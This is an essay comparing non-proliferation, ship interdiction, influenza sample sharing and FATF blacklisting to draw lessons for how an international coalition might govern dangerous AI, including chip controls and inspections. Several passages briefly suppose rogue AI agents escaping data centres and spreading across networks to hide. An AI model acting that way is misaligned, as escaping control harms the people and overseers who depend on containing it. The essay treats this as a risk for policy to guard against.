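The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver on 6 September 2008. In *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008), the members say they want "the widest possible implementation" of the NPT, which India had never signed. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones, admit inspectors to the civilian sites and continue its voluntary halt on nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, called India's commitment to give inspectors wider powers largely symbolic because the weapons plants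 stayed closed to them.

New Zealand said it expected India's Nuclear Suppliers Group waiver to become void if India tested another nuclear weapon, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements, but the waiver has no clause that would end it automatically. Six governments had openly opposed the US-India nuclear deal, and WILPF, a women's peace organization, accused the United States of "strong-arm pressure" on them. If the accusation is fair, membership gave small states little more control over the group's rules than India had from outside.

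Pakistan wanted the same exemption and did not get it. China kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an older agreement allowed the sales. It has also blocked India's application to join the suppliers' group on the ground that India has not signed the NPT. India got its exemption because it was large enough to withstand 34 years of denial and valuable enough for the most powerful supplier to change its mind. China could expect to outlast an AI embargo in the same way, but a small state such as Laos could not.

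The treaty's main rule has otherwise held up well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American security guarantees explain some of this restraint, in Germany and Japan for instance, and so does the expense of building bombs. But many countries without such a guarantee have also kept to the rule, even though it treats them as second-class.

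Other states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and then violated it. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, responded in 1997 with a stronger system that also lets it look for undeclared sites, but countries may decline to join it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

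The recognized nuclear powers have done less to keep their own promise. In May 2026, representatives of some 190 governments failed to agree on a modest final document at the treaty's review conference, the third such failure in a row (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concluded that governments still support the treaty strongly in words but follow through weakly.

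The immediate dispute was over Iran. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international safeguards. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025. But Israel, one of the attackers, has never joined the treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and other governments may conclude from the attacks that accepting inspectors will not protect them.

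### Boarding ships

In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a ship in the Arabian Sea and found North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them. No law forbade the sale, so the United States let the ship go.

Five months later President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a scheme to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. The United States and ten allies had written its principles by September 2003. It has no secretariat or budget of its own, and governments that endorse it take on few commitments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, they should name a contact for interdiction requests, be willing to take part in exercises and operations, and consider signing further agreements.

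Outsiders objected to the Proliferation Security Initiative mainly on legal grounds. On the high seas, a warship may not normally board a foreign merchant ship without permission from its flag state, the country where it is registered. The Council on Foreign Relations lists China, India, Indonesia and Malaysia among the countries that questioned the initiative's legality, and says that Russia and China feared it would become a blockade of North Korea. Indonesia and Malaysia border the Strait of Malacca, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and were wary of foreign navies policing it. India had to consider that members of an initiative against nuclear smuggling might one day treat its own programme as suspect. RAND's *Enhancement by Enlargement* counted China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan as the key hold-outs when 91 governments had joined.

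The United States dealt with part of the legal problem by asking for permission in advance. It signed boarding agreements with eleven flag states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, whose registers cover a large share of the world's merchant shipping. Under Liberia's agreement, the United States may presume consent if Liberia does not answer a request within two hours. Boarding a ship with its flag state's consent does not violate that state's sovereignty, so these agreements left the general law of the sea unchanged. They did not authorize the United States to board Chinese or Indian ships.

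Malaysia's position changed slowly. In October 2003, German and Italian officials diverted a ship bound for Libya and found uranium centrifuge parts made by a Malaysian company, which said it had not known their purpose. Malaysia passed a strict export-control law in 2010 and endorsed the PSI in April 2014, during the first visit by an American president in almost 50 years. NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear risks, lists Malaysia as the 103rd state to endorse it. ISIS Malaysia's *International security takes a surge forward* (2014) remarked that the announcement had major implications for the country but received little attention.

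By 2014 the scheme had existed for eleven years without becoming a blockade, and endorsing it created no binding duty. The Malaysian government also wanted better relations with Washington. Any of these could explain why Malaysia endorsed the scheme, and it might not have endorsed a stricter one.

China never joined the PSI, but it accepted a similar practice through the Security Council, where it has a veto. In June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, China voted for a resolution that called on all states to inspect suspicious North Korean cargo on the high seas, with the flag state's consent. Unlike the PSI's proposal, the resolution applied to only one country, and China had helped to write it.

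Whether a state has endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a poor measure of how much it cooperates. India has attended PSI exercises as an observer without joining, and in 1999, before the PSI existed, Indian customs officers seized missile components from a North Korean ship. Many members contribute very little. The Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative* lists 105 subscribing states but notes that the original eleven host a disproportionate share of the exercises.

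The Council on Foreign Relations called the scheme a success and credited it with more than two dozen interdictions. That number is hard to judge, because governments keep most operations secret and nobody knows how many shipments got through.

### Indonesia's influenza viruses

Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent influenza viruses to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), which uses them to track outbreaks and choose vaccine strains. Indonesia belonged to the WHO and to this network, so its case concerns exclusion from the network's benefits. *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)* describes the network as largely informal and based on trust. Scientists had developed it through custom, without asking governments to agree on who would own the samples or what their suppliers would receive.

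The H5N1 bird flu virus killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country in the mid-2000s. In late 2006 the government decided to stop sending virus samples to the WHO. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, officials had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the supplying countries. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the products made from them.

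Indonesia also relied on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognizes states' sovereign rights over their genetic resources. It claimed that these resources included viruses found on its territory. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* calls this claim "viral sovereignty" and says that nobody had explicitly invoked the convention over human pathogens before. The drafters had been thinking more of plants and animals, but a sample taken in Jakarta is under Indonesian jurisdiction, and the WHO had no power to seize it.

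Indonesia withheld its H5N1 samples for most of 2007, and other developing countries supported it. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, written that year, called the refusal potentially dangerous for global public health. It was also dangerous for Indonesians, because scientists who cannot track how a virus is changing may prepare the wrong vaccine. Some sharing resumed in September 2007, but the underlying dispute lasted nearly four more years.

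During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, rich countries had reserved most of the early vaccine and poorer countries waited for donations that came late, as Indonesia had predicted. In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which commits countries to share pandemic influenza viruses quickly and companies to provide benefits in return. A vaccine maker that wants the samples has to sign a contract, in which it can, for example, promise to donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it comes off the production line. Companies that use the network also together pay about $28 million a year towards preparedness. The contracts are binding, although the framework is not a treaty.

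Countries have mostly kept sharing since then, though not always promptly. In 2018 American officials complained that China had held back samples of another bird flu virus, H7N9, for more than a year.

The 2011 framework covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential, so it did not apply to Covid-19, and rich countries again bought most of the first vaccines. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement. The committee vote was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The members postponed the hardest part, an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits.

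That annex was still unfinished a year later, in May 2026, when the assembly extended the talks. Negotiators now have to present a text at a special session before the end of 2026 or at the assembly of May 2027. The WHO cannot open the agreement for signature until members adopt the annex. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, reports that developing countries want companies and laboratories to sign binding contracts when they get access to a pathogen or its genetic sequence. These countries have handed over samples on trust before, and they do not want to rely on later goodwill.

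Withholding samples does not always work. In 2016 Brazilian law slowed foreign scientists' access to samples of the Zika virus. The virus then spread to Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could collect it themselves, so negotiating with Brazil became pointless.

### The bankers' blacklist

In 1989 the G7 governments and a few others set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 they added terrorist financing to its remit. FATF (2022) counted only 37 member countries and territories plus two regional organizations, together accounting for about 85 per cent of the world's GDP, but 206 jurisdictions had committed themselves to its 40 recommendations. Most of the 206 belong only to regional bodies that spread and monitor the standards. The political scientist Julia Morse described an early "coercive process"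 in which countries had to comply whether or not they had helped to make the rules.

The FATF cannot fine anyone or impose sanctions. Instead, since 2010 it has publicly listed countries that fall short of its standards, most of them on the "grey list." A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve and is listed if it does not. The FATF has formally called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

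In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argued that banks punish the listed countries. Regulators require banks to look harder at risky customers and fine banks that don't, and the list is an easy way to decide who is risky. Banks therefore delay payments to and from listed countries, charge more for them, or stop doing business there. The listed country's own banks then press their government to pass the missing laws. In the Philippines, companies that transfer money home for workers abroad also pushed strongly for reform.

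Morse tested this by tracking when up to 137 countries made terrorist financing a crime to the FATF's standard between 2010 and 2015. The statistical model compared listed and unlisted countries that had not yet done so, controlling for differences such as terrorism risk, democracy and alliance with the United States. In the versions in the article's appendix, listed countries were mostly six to ten times as likely as unlisted ones to pass the law in any given month. The effect was larger where banks did more business across borders, as the argument about banks predicts.

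Morse also reported that about 25 per cent of unlisted countries had such a law after 60 months, compared with nearly all listed ones. This is consistent with listed countries adopting the law at nine times the rate. If 75 per cent of unlisted countries still lack it after five years, about 8 per cent of listed countries should (0.75 to the ninth power). The FATF had listed 57 countries by June 2016, and 46 of them had reformed enough to come off, including Kenya, Indonesia and Ethiopia. Germany and Brazil, FATF members that were not on the list, passed comprehensive laws more slowly than many of the outsiders.

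This is the best evidence that a club can change the laws of countries it excludes. The evidence that banks were the reason is weaker. Morse found that listing was associated with a fall in international bank lending, but the result depends heavily on which countries are in the sample. With 2,680 quarterly observations instead of 656, the fall shrinks to between 2 and 3 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Banks can also consult many other lists and buy detailed information on individual clients. Governments may have passed the laws because they feared a loss of business that often did not happen.

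More recent work supports Morse on the financial effects of listing. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) looked for sudden changes at the date of listing and used machine learning to control for other influences on capital flows. They estimated that grey-listing cuts inflows of bank money and capital by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that a country recovers only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after it complies and leaves the list.

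Passing laws against financial crime has also proved easier than making them work. The FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But of the 120 countries it had assessed, 97 per cent had low or moderate ratings for how well banks, lawyers, estate agents and other businesses prevented money laundering and terrorist financing. The FATF complained of a "tick box" approach. Morse noted that countries with strong laws on terrorist financing later had fewer attacks, but said that this did not show that the laws caused the decline.

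More than 80 per cent of Financial Action Task Force (FATF) members understood their own risks and responded to them well, compared with 19 per cent of the countries that belonged only to regional bodies. Helping to write the rules may make a government better at applying them, but FATF members are also mostly richer and have more officials to do the work.

Some outsiders had to adopt rules they hardly needed. Morse asked why Fiji, with few officials and little financial crime, should have to adopt the same laws as a major banking centre. For a time Vanuatu and Nauru lost nearly all their links to international banks. The FATF presses every country to make information about companies' real owners available, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report it.

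The FATF has opened up a little. Indonesia, on the list from 2010 to 2015, became a full member in 2023. At the June 2026 meeting, Jamaica and Nigeria took part as guests in their own right, according to FATF (2026), and a new advisory group brought in the chairs of the regional bodies. The members also amended their rules so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid. They still decide which countries go on the list. In June they added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and in October they removed four countries and warned Vietnam about slow reform, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

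### Compliance on paper and in practice

| | NPT and nuclear suppliers | Proliferation Security Initiative | Influenza viruses | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | The United States and the Soviet Union, then the exporters | The United States and ten allies | WHO scientists, by custom | The G7 and a few others |
| Main objection | Two classes of state | Boardings without clear legal authority | Free samples, unaffordable vaccines | No say in costly rules |
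| What objectors did | India refused to sign and built a bomb | Stayed out, helped case by case or joined late | Indonesia withheld samples | Mostly passed the laws |
| What the regime changed | Exempted India | Sought flag states' consent in advance | Traded samples for vaccines by contract | Gave outsiders some seats and guest places |
| Compliance on paper | Nearly universal | 105 endorsements | Adopted by the WHO's members | 76 per cent have adequate laws |
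| Compliance in practice | Nine nuclear-armed states, little disarmament | Unknown | Mostly good, with delays | Weak almost everywhere |

Governments complied most superficially with rules they could satisfy by publishing something. A parliament can copy most of a terrorist-financing law from another country, and an assessor in Paris can read it. But applying the law depends on thousands of bank clerks and estate agents who gain nothing by asking their customers awkward questions. Similarly, if an AI coalition told Kenya to ban dangerous training runs, Kenya might pass the law within a year without having any official trained to tell what a data centre was running.

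The nuclear rules work better in practice because inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium and compare the results with a country's records. But Iraq evaded these checks by enriching uranium at undeclared sites. Paper promises matter even less in the influenza network, where compliance requires a sample to reach the laboratory. Indonesia could withhold a virus that the WHO needed, but a country on the FATF's grey list has nothing comparable to withhold.

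### Where AI differs

Advanced chips resemble nuclear material in that few companies can make them and a government can count them. But weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, whereas the same chips can run a hospital's records or train a dangerous model, so counting chips does not show how they are used. A trained model is even harder to control because a thief can copy it without limit, which is impossible with plutonium.

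India's example also offers a coalition some encouragement. The suppliers failed to make India give up its weapons, but they slowed its civilian nuclear programme for decades. If the most dangerous period in AI lasts only a few years, a much shorter delay might be enough. The delay would have to come before the excluded country had learned to make its own chips, and China has been working on that since before the American controls.

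Consent to inspections in advance could work for computing much as it did for shipping. A few flag states gave the United States access to much of the world's merchant fleet, and much of the world's computing power is under the control of a small number of cloud companies and host countries. Malaysia, for example, could agree beforehand to inspections of data centres that foreign companies rent there. It would have more at stake than Liberia does in a Liberian-flagged ship that never visits the country, because the building, the electricity supply and some of the customers would be Malaysian. Inspectors would also learn less than they do on ships, where a missile is easy to recognize, because they can tell little about what a model can do from examining the server that runs it.

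Outside states would have some of Indonesia's bargaining power if a rogue AI first appeared on their networks, because the coalition would want their records quickly. They could ask for defensive tools in return. That power might last only days, since an AI that spreads through computer networks would soon turn up in coalition countries, as Zika did in Puerto Rico. But a delay of a few days could matter much more with software than with a virus.

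The methods of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) would be the most tempting to copy, but they would put less pressure on listed countries if the AI coalition were aimed partly at China. The coalition could publish a list of countries with weak AI controls, and cloud companies that feared fines might restrict customers there. The FATF's members include both the United States and China, so a country it lists has no large financial system outside the rules to turn to. A country on the AI list could still use Chinese models, so only the loss of American chips would worry it much.

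Regulators can also tolerate poor compliance on money laundering, because one missed transfer seldom causes a catastrophe. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause one, a coalition would need nearly every developer capable of building it to comply in practice. Such developers are far fewer than banks, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. Weak enforcement in Fiji would matter very little, and laws that 200 governments had passed under pressure would not replace restraint in those two countries.

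## Which measures need outsiders' compliance, and when would they give it?

A coalition can provide some protections alone, and outsiders can do little to stop it. Other protections fail as soon as one government or company refuses to take part, so a coalition trying to provide these loses more by angering outsiders.

### Best efforts and weakest links

A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they pay for it. Economists usually assume that its supply is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under a best-shot rule the supply equals the largest single contribution, and under a weakest-link rule it equals the smallest, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. If three people contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the supply is 16 units if contributions are added, 9 under best-shot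 and 2 under weakest-link.

The economist Scott Barrett later applied the idea to global dangers. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth, which one country could deflect alone and would have every reason to. Eradicating smallpox, by contrast, required every country to take part. The last naturally spread case was in Somalia in 1977, and the disease might still exist if health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and the same campaign might well have failed after that. Climate change follows the usual rule, because it depends on everyone's total emissions and one small country's refusal does little damage.

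Weakest-link protection quickly becomes less reliable as the number of participants grows. If 20 states must all comply and each does so independently with a probability of 0.95, the chance that all of them comply is about 36 per cent (0.95^20). With five states it would be 77 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance with 20 states, each would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable. Governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. The chance of full compliance may therefore be higher than 36 per cent, but when compliance fails, several states may drop out together.

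Hirshleifer also showed that people neglect weakest-link goods less than best-shot ones, because nobody can leave a weakest-link good to someone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly supported this with laboratory experiments. But the result helps only if everybody wants the good. A government that considers rogue AI a remote danger can fail to do its part without feeling that it has lost anything.

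### What each measure needs from outsiders

| Measure | Whose effort decides the result | What outsiders would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing defensive tools | The best developer finds the flaw, then each owner repairs a system | Install the repair |
| Chip denial | Every major supplier, and every country that could resell or rent out chips | Third countries must police resale and rental; the target need do nothing |
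| Restricted model access | Every developer with a comparable model | Refrain from releasing an equivalent |
| Monitoring for rogue AI | The total coverage of networks, or the weakest link if every copy matters | Share records and report incidents |
| Repairing or disabling systems abroad | One skilled operator for one machine, every host country if copies have spread | Let the operators in, or at least not obstruct them |
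| Sabotage | One attacker can delay one project | Nothing, unless the aim is to stop them from rebuilding |

Several of these measures begin with work that one actor can do alone but then need many others to comply. One good model can find a software flaw for everyone, but each hospital still has to install the repair. A hospital that fails to do so mostly endangers its own patients, so a coalition can tolerate some failures. But if an escaped AI system needs only one unrepaired network to hide in, every network has to be repaired.

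Restricting access to models comes closest to a weakest-link problem. If four companies lock up a model that can help design a pathogen and a fifth puts an equivalent on the internet, the first four have only delayed its spread. For now, nearly every company that could be the fifth is American or Chinese, so a promise from Kenya would add almost nothing. That will change as the cost of training a model of a given ability falls. A coalition that can ignore most outside states today may need many of them in a few years, and they may be less willing to cooperate if it has treated them badly.

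### Fear, interest and acceptance

Hurd argues in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* that governments obey rules for three broad reasons: they fear punishment, expect to gain, or consider the rule legitimate, meaning they think they ought to obey it. Malaysia might require its data centres to report suspicious training runs because Washington would otherwise cut off their chip supply, because a rogue AI could wreck Malaysian servers, or because Malaysian officials helped write the rule and feel bound by it.

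Hurd expects a system based on coercion to spend heavily on surveillance and still get poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. Each use of coercion also makes voluntary compliance less likely the next time. Coercion is especially unsuited to work that requires initiative. A coalition can force a government to stop a shipment of chips, but it would struggle to make that government's engineers curious about an odd pattern in their network traffic.

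Hurd uses "legitimacy" to mean a government's own belief that a rule ought to be obeyed, whether or not others think the rule is just. The belief may come from the rule's content or from the way states agreed on it. His main example is sovereignty, which he thinks most states respect largely out of habit and conviction, without calculating each time whether an invasion would benefit them. If he is right, a coalition that overrides sovereignty to enforce a new AI rule will damage one of the few rules that most governments already follow without much policing.

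### Do states comply only when someone can punish them?

In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments often break treaties without deciding to. The text may be vague, the ministry may lack money or trained staff, or circumstances may have changed. In such cases, clearer rules, technical help and openness about what everyone is doing will achieve more than threats. Chayes and Chayes also thought that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. For AI, that level varies greatly with the measure. An unrepaired hospital is much easier to tolerate than a released pathogen-design model.

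A treaty can also fail even when every member complies with it. Chayes and Chayes mention the whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. An AI treaty that regulated only training runs above a very high limit could fail in the same way.

The main reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), who argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments may keep most of their treaties because they sign mostly easy ones. They imagined a school board member who finds no more mistakes at school concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals than in other districts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that the district's orchestras have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

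Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent retaliation sustains a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen.

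The same AI rule can be deeper for one country than for another. A ban on building superintelligence would require Kenya to give up nothing today, but the United States and China would have to give up something both badly want. Chayes and Chayes's account therefore fits most outside states better, while Downs and colleagues' account better fits the few whose restraint matters most. If Kenya failed to report a rogue AI, the most likely reason would be that nobody at the ministry knew what to look for, and a fine would not fix that. If a Chinese laboratory secretly broke the ban, training Chinese officials would not help much.

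### A simple rule for compliance

The three motives combine into a rough formula. A state complies if the benefits it gets from complying, the value it places on obeying a rule it accepts, and the expected penalty for refusing together outweigh the burden of complying. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty.

Suppose a coalition asks a country to open its data centres to inspection. By complying, the country would lose 10 units in money, secrets and pride. It expects benefits worth 3, places no value on the rule itself, and has a 40 per cent chance of a penalty of 12 if it cheats. Its reasons to comply add up to 3 + 0 + (0.4 × 12) = 7.8, less than the 10 it would lose, so it resists. The table changes a few of these illustrative numbers.

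| What changes | Benefits | Acceptance | Expected penalty | Total | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 | 7.8 | 10 | Resists |
| The country accepts the rule | 3 | 3 | 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 | 10.8 | 10 | Complies |
| Detection improves | 3 | 0 | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 | 10.2 | 10 | Complies |
| Detection improves, but intrudes more | 3 | 0 | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 | 10.2 | 12 | Resists |
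| Detection improves, but the country resents the rule | 3 | −2 | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 | 8.2 | 10 | Resists |
| The country accepts the rule, but another supplier halves the penalty | 3 | 3 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 8.4 | 10 | Resists |

Better detection works only if inspections do not become a burden. If they raise the cost to 12, the coalition would need a detection rate above 75 per cent to compensate. It could raise the penalty instead, but outsiders might doubt that it would impose a very harsh one for a minor breach.

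The benefits of complying are probably small for outsiders at present. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based partly on a workshop that June, reports that middle powers and emerging economies worry mainly about depending on foreigners and about foreigners extracting their resources. Rogue agents and AI-assisted biological attacks seem remote to many of them. Even the American order against Anthropic's Fable model mostly drew attention to the "kill switch". The memo suggests that a serious cross-border accident could change this, so a country that refuses inspectors this year might invite them in after its power grid fails.

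The formula treats a state as a single calculating decision-maker, but a foreign ministry may sign a rule that a telecommunications company then ignores. Its terms also affect one another, because a threat can make a country resent a rule it would otherwise have accepted.

### What sanctions have achieved

Sanctions have the longest record of any peaceful penalty. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, counts about a third of 224 episodes since 1914 as successes. His bar is fairly low: the target must have met at least part of the demand, and sanctions must have contributed substantially. From 1970 to 2014, sanctions succeeded in 16 of 35 cases where the sender wanted a modest policy change, and in 15 of 53 cases with the most ambitious aims, such as weakening another country's armed forces.

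Sanctions work more often against friendly countries than hostile ones. They succeeded in 46 per cent of episodes when the two countries had been on cordial terms and in 18 per cent when they had been antagonists. They also succeeded more often against democracies (47 per cent) than against autocracies (27 per cent). An AI coalition could therefore put effective pressure on Canada, which it has little reason to fear, and would have the most trouble pressuring China.

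Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed an earlier version of the same data, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of those successes. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the other 35, eight showed no evidence of any concession, six were not economic sanctions, and three were too unclear to count. He attributes the low number partly to nationalism, since people will put up with a good deal of hardship to avoid giving in to foreigners.

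Hufbauer and Pape disagree partly because they address different questions. Hufbauer asks whether sanctions helped, while Pape asks whether they can win a major political concession without force. Pape's answer, which is very discouraging, is the one that a coalition that had ruled out force would need.

A newer database covers 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report in *Economic Sanctions* that about 40 per cent of the 455 cases that cited human rights ended in full or partial success and 15 per cent in failure, with most of the rest still in force. But the database relies on what the sanctioning governments announced when they lifted the measures, and a government that wants to end an embargo has reason to claim success.

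Felbermayr and colleagues also report that sanctions by several countries together do significantly more economic damage than sanctions by one, which favours a coalition. But targets adapt. China and India's share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from 26 per cent in 2021 to close to 75 per cent by early 2023. Under trade sanctions, Iran raised production in some branches of farming by up to 30 per cent. A country cut off from American AI models could adapt much faster by downloading Chinese ones, though it would have more trouble replacing the chips.

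Counts of sanctions leave out many threats that worked, because a government that gives in to a threat is never sanctioned. According to Hufbauer, the mere threat of sanctions dissuaded South Korea and Taiwan from seeking nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Both depended on the United States for protection against a dangerous neighbour, so they had more to lose than most states.

These success rates are weak evidence about chip controls on China. Pape distinguishes sanctions, which are meant to change a government's mind, from a strategic embargo, which withholds particular goods to delay an adversary's military progress. An embargo can succeed even if the other government never concedes, as long as the delay is long enough to be useful.

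### Have chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and the controls kept changing. Chinese companies also got around them by using weaker chips, smuggling in restricted ones and renting access to chips abroad. From 2025 the US government approved some sales itself, so any effect the controls have had came despite these gaps.

The shortage was real. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is twice the number planned for the single complex at Ekibastuz in Kazakhstan.

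The shortage did not keep Chinese models far behind. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which were made to comply with the 2022 rules. V3 was the basis of the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* described Chinese AI as closing the gap in ability at a much lower price. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that by December the best downloadable model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Anthropic had hoped for an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

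But a gap of three months does not show that the controls failed. Distillation lets a follower catch up with less computing power than the leader needed, and the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released. Comparing the best models also does not show how many copies each country can run. A country short of chips may have an excellent model but be unable to run millions of AI agents for research or war.

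The controls probably also sped up Chinese chipmaking, although China already wanted its own industry and had set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main American controls. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a surprisingly advanced Chinese-made processor, and in May 2024 China created a third and larger fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia, which subsidies could not easily have done. Nvidia did lose customers in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He called the controls a failure, though he had sales to protect.

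Machines for making the most advanced chips have been harder to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of a machine that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028.

The controls have most likely deprived China of computing power for several years while hastening the day it no longer needs American chips. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the most dangerous period in AI comes before 2028 or so, but if it comes in the 2030s, the coalition will have used its best means of pressure too early.

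### When criticism backfires

A coalition might instead try to shame a government that tolerated a reckless AI project. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, studied why the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, reported foreign pressure over human rights in China even though censors can hide most foreign criticism. The newspaper reported at least 228 instances between 1979 and 2011, mostly of pressure from the United States, and especially when relations were tense.

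In a survey experiment, Gruffydd-Jones showed some Chinese citizens criticism of their country's record on women's rights. Those who read American criticism became more likely to say that China respected these rights well enough and less willing to sign a petition for improvements. Criticism from the African Union had no effect. The American criticism did not backfire when it clearly targeted the Chinese government and not the country as a whole.

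Economic pressure can produce a similar reaction. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) describes three survey experiments in which American protectionism reduced Chinese citizens' support for international trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation had the same result, as did one in Argentina. Support fell partly because respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular.

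Foreign criticism doesn't always cause a backlash, though. Gruffydd-Jones later noted that people in some other experiments became more critical of their own government after hearing that foreigners disapproved of it. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the reaction depends much on the relationship between the states, and that criticism from a rival is more likely to provoke defiance than criticism from a friend.

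These experiments measure what people tell a researcher soon after reading a short text, and Chinese citizens do not set AI policy. But Chinese scientists who want stricter safety rules have to argue for them in public and inside the Party, and an American campaign against "reckless Chinese AI" could make them look like they are helping Washington. If the complaint came from an African or Brazilian institute and named one laboratory, the scientists could at least repeat it safely.

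### How backlash weakens safety

Some forms of resistance would leave the coalition knowing less about dangerous AI than it did before it applied pressure.

The most direct response is concealment. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear work in secret, and inspectors did not find the enrichment programme for ten years. An AI developer that feared sabotage could spread its work across rented data centres under several company names. It would also have to do without outside testers, who might reveal the project, so its system would receive less scrutiny than one developed in the open.

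A government may also keep quiet about accidents. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus. Britain, the European Union and the United States then restricted travel from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that they were punishing the country for its good science. An official who remembers this might hesitate to report that an AI agent had escaped from a local data centre, especially if the coalition claimed a right to disable the site. Indonesia withheld influenza virus samples openly and bargained over them, but other states could not bargain over an AI accident that a government had hidden, and the agent would keep spreading.

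A state that thinks inspectors will guide the next attack usually refuses inspection. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 2025, after the Israeli and American attacks. The agency could then no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The strikes may have delayed Iran's programme, but they also left outsiders much less able to monitor it.

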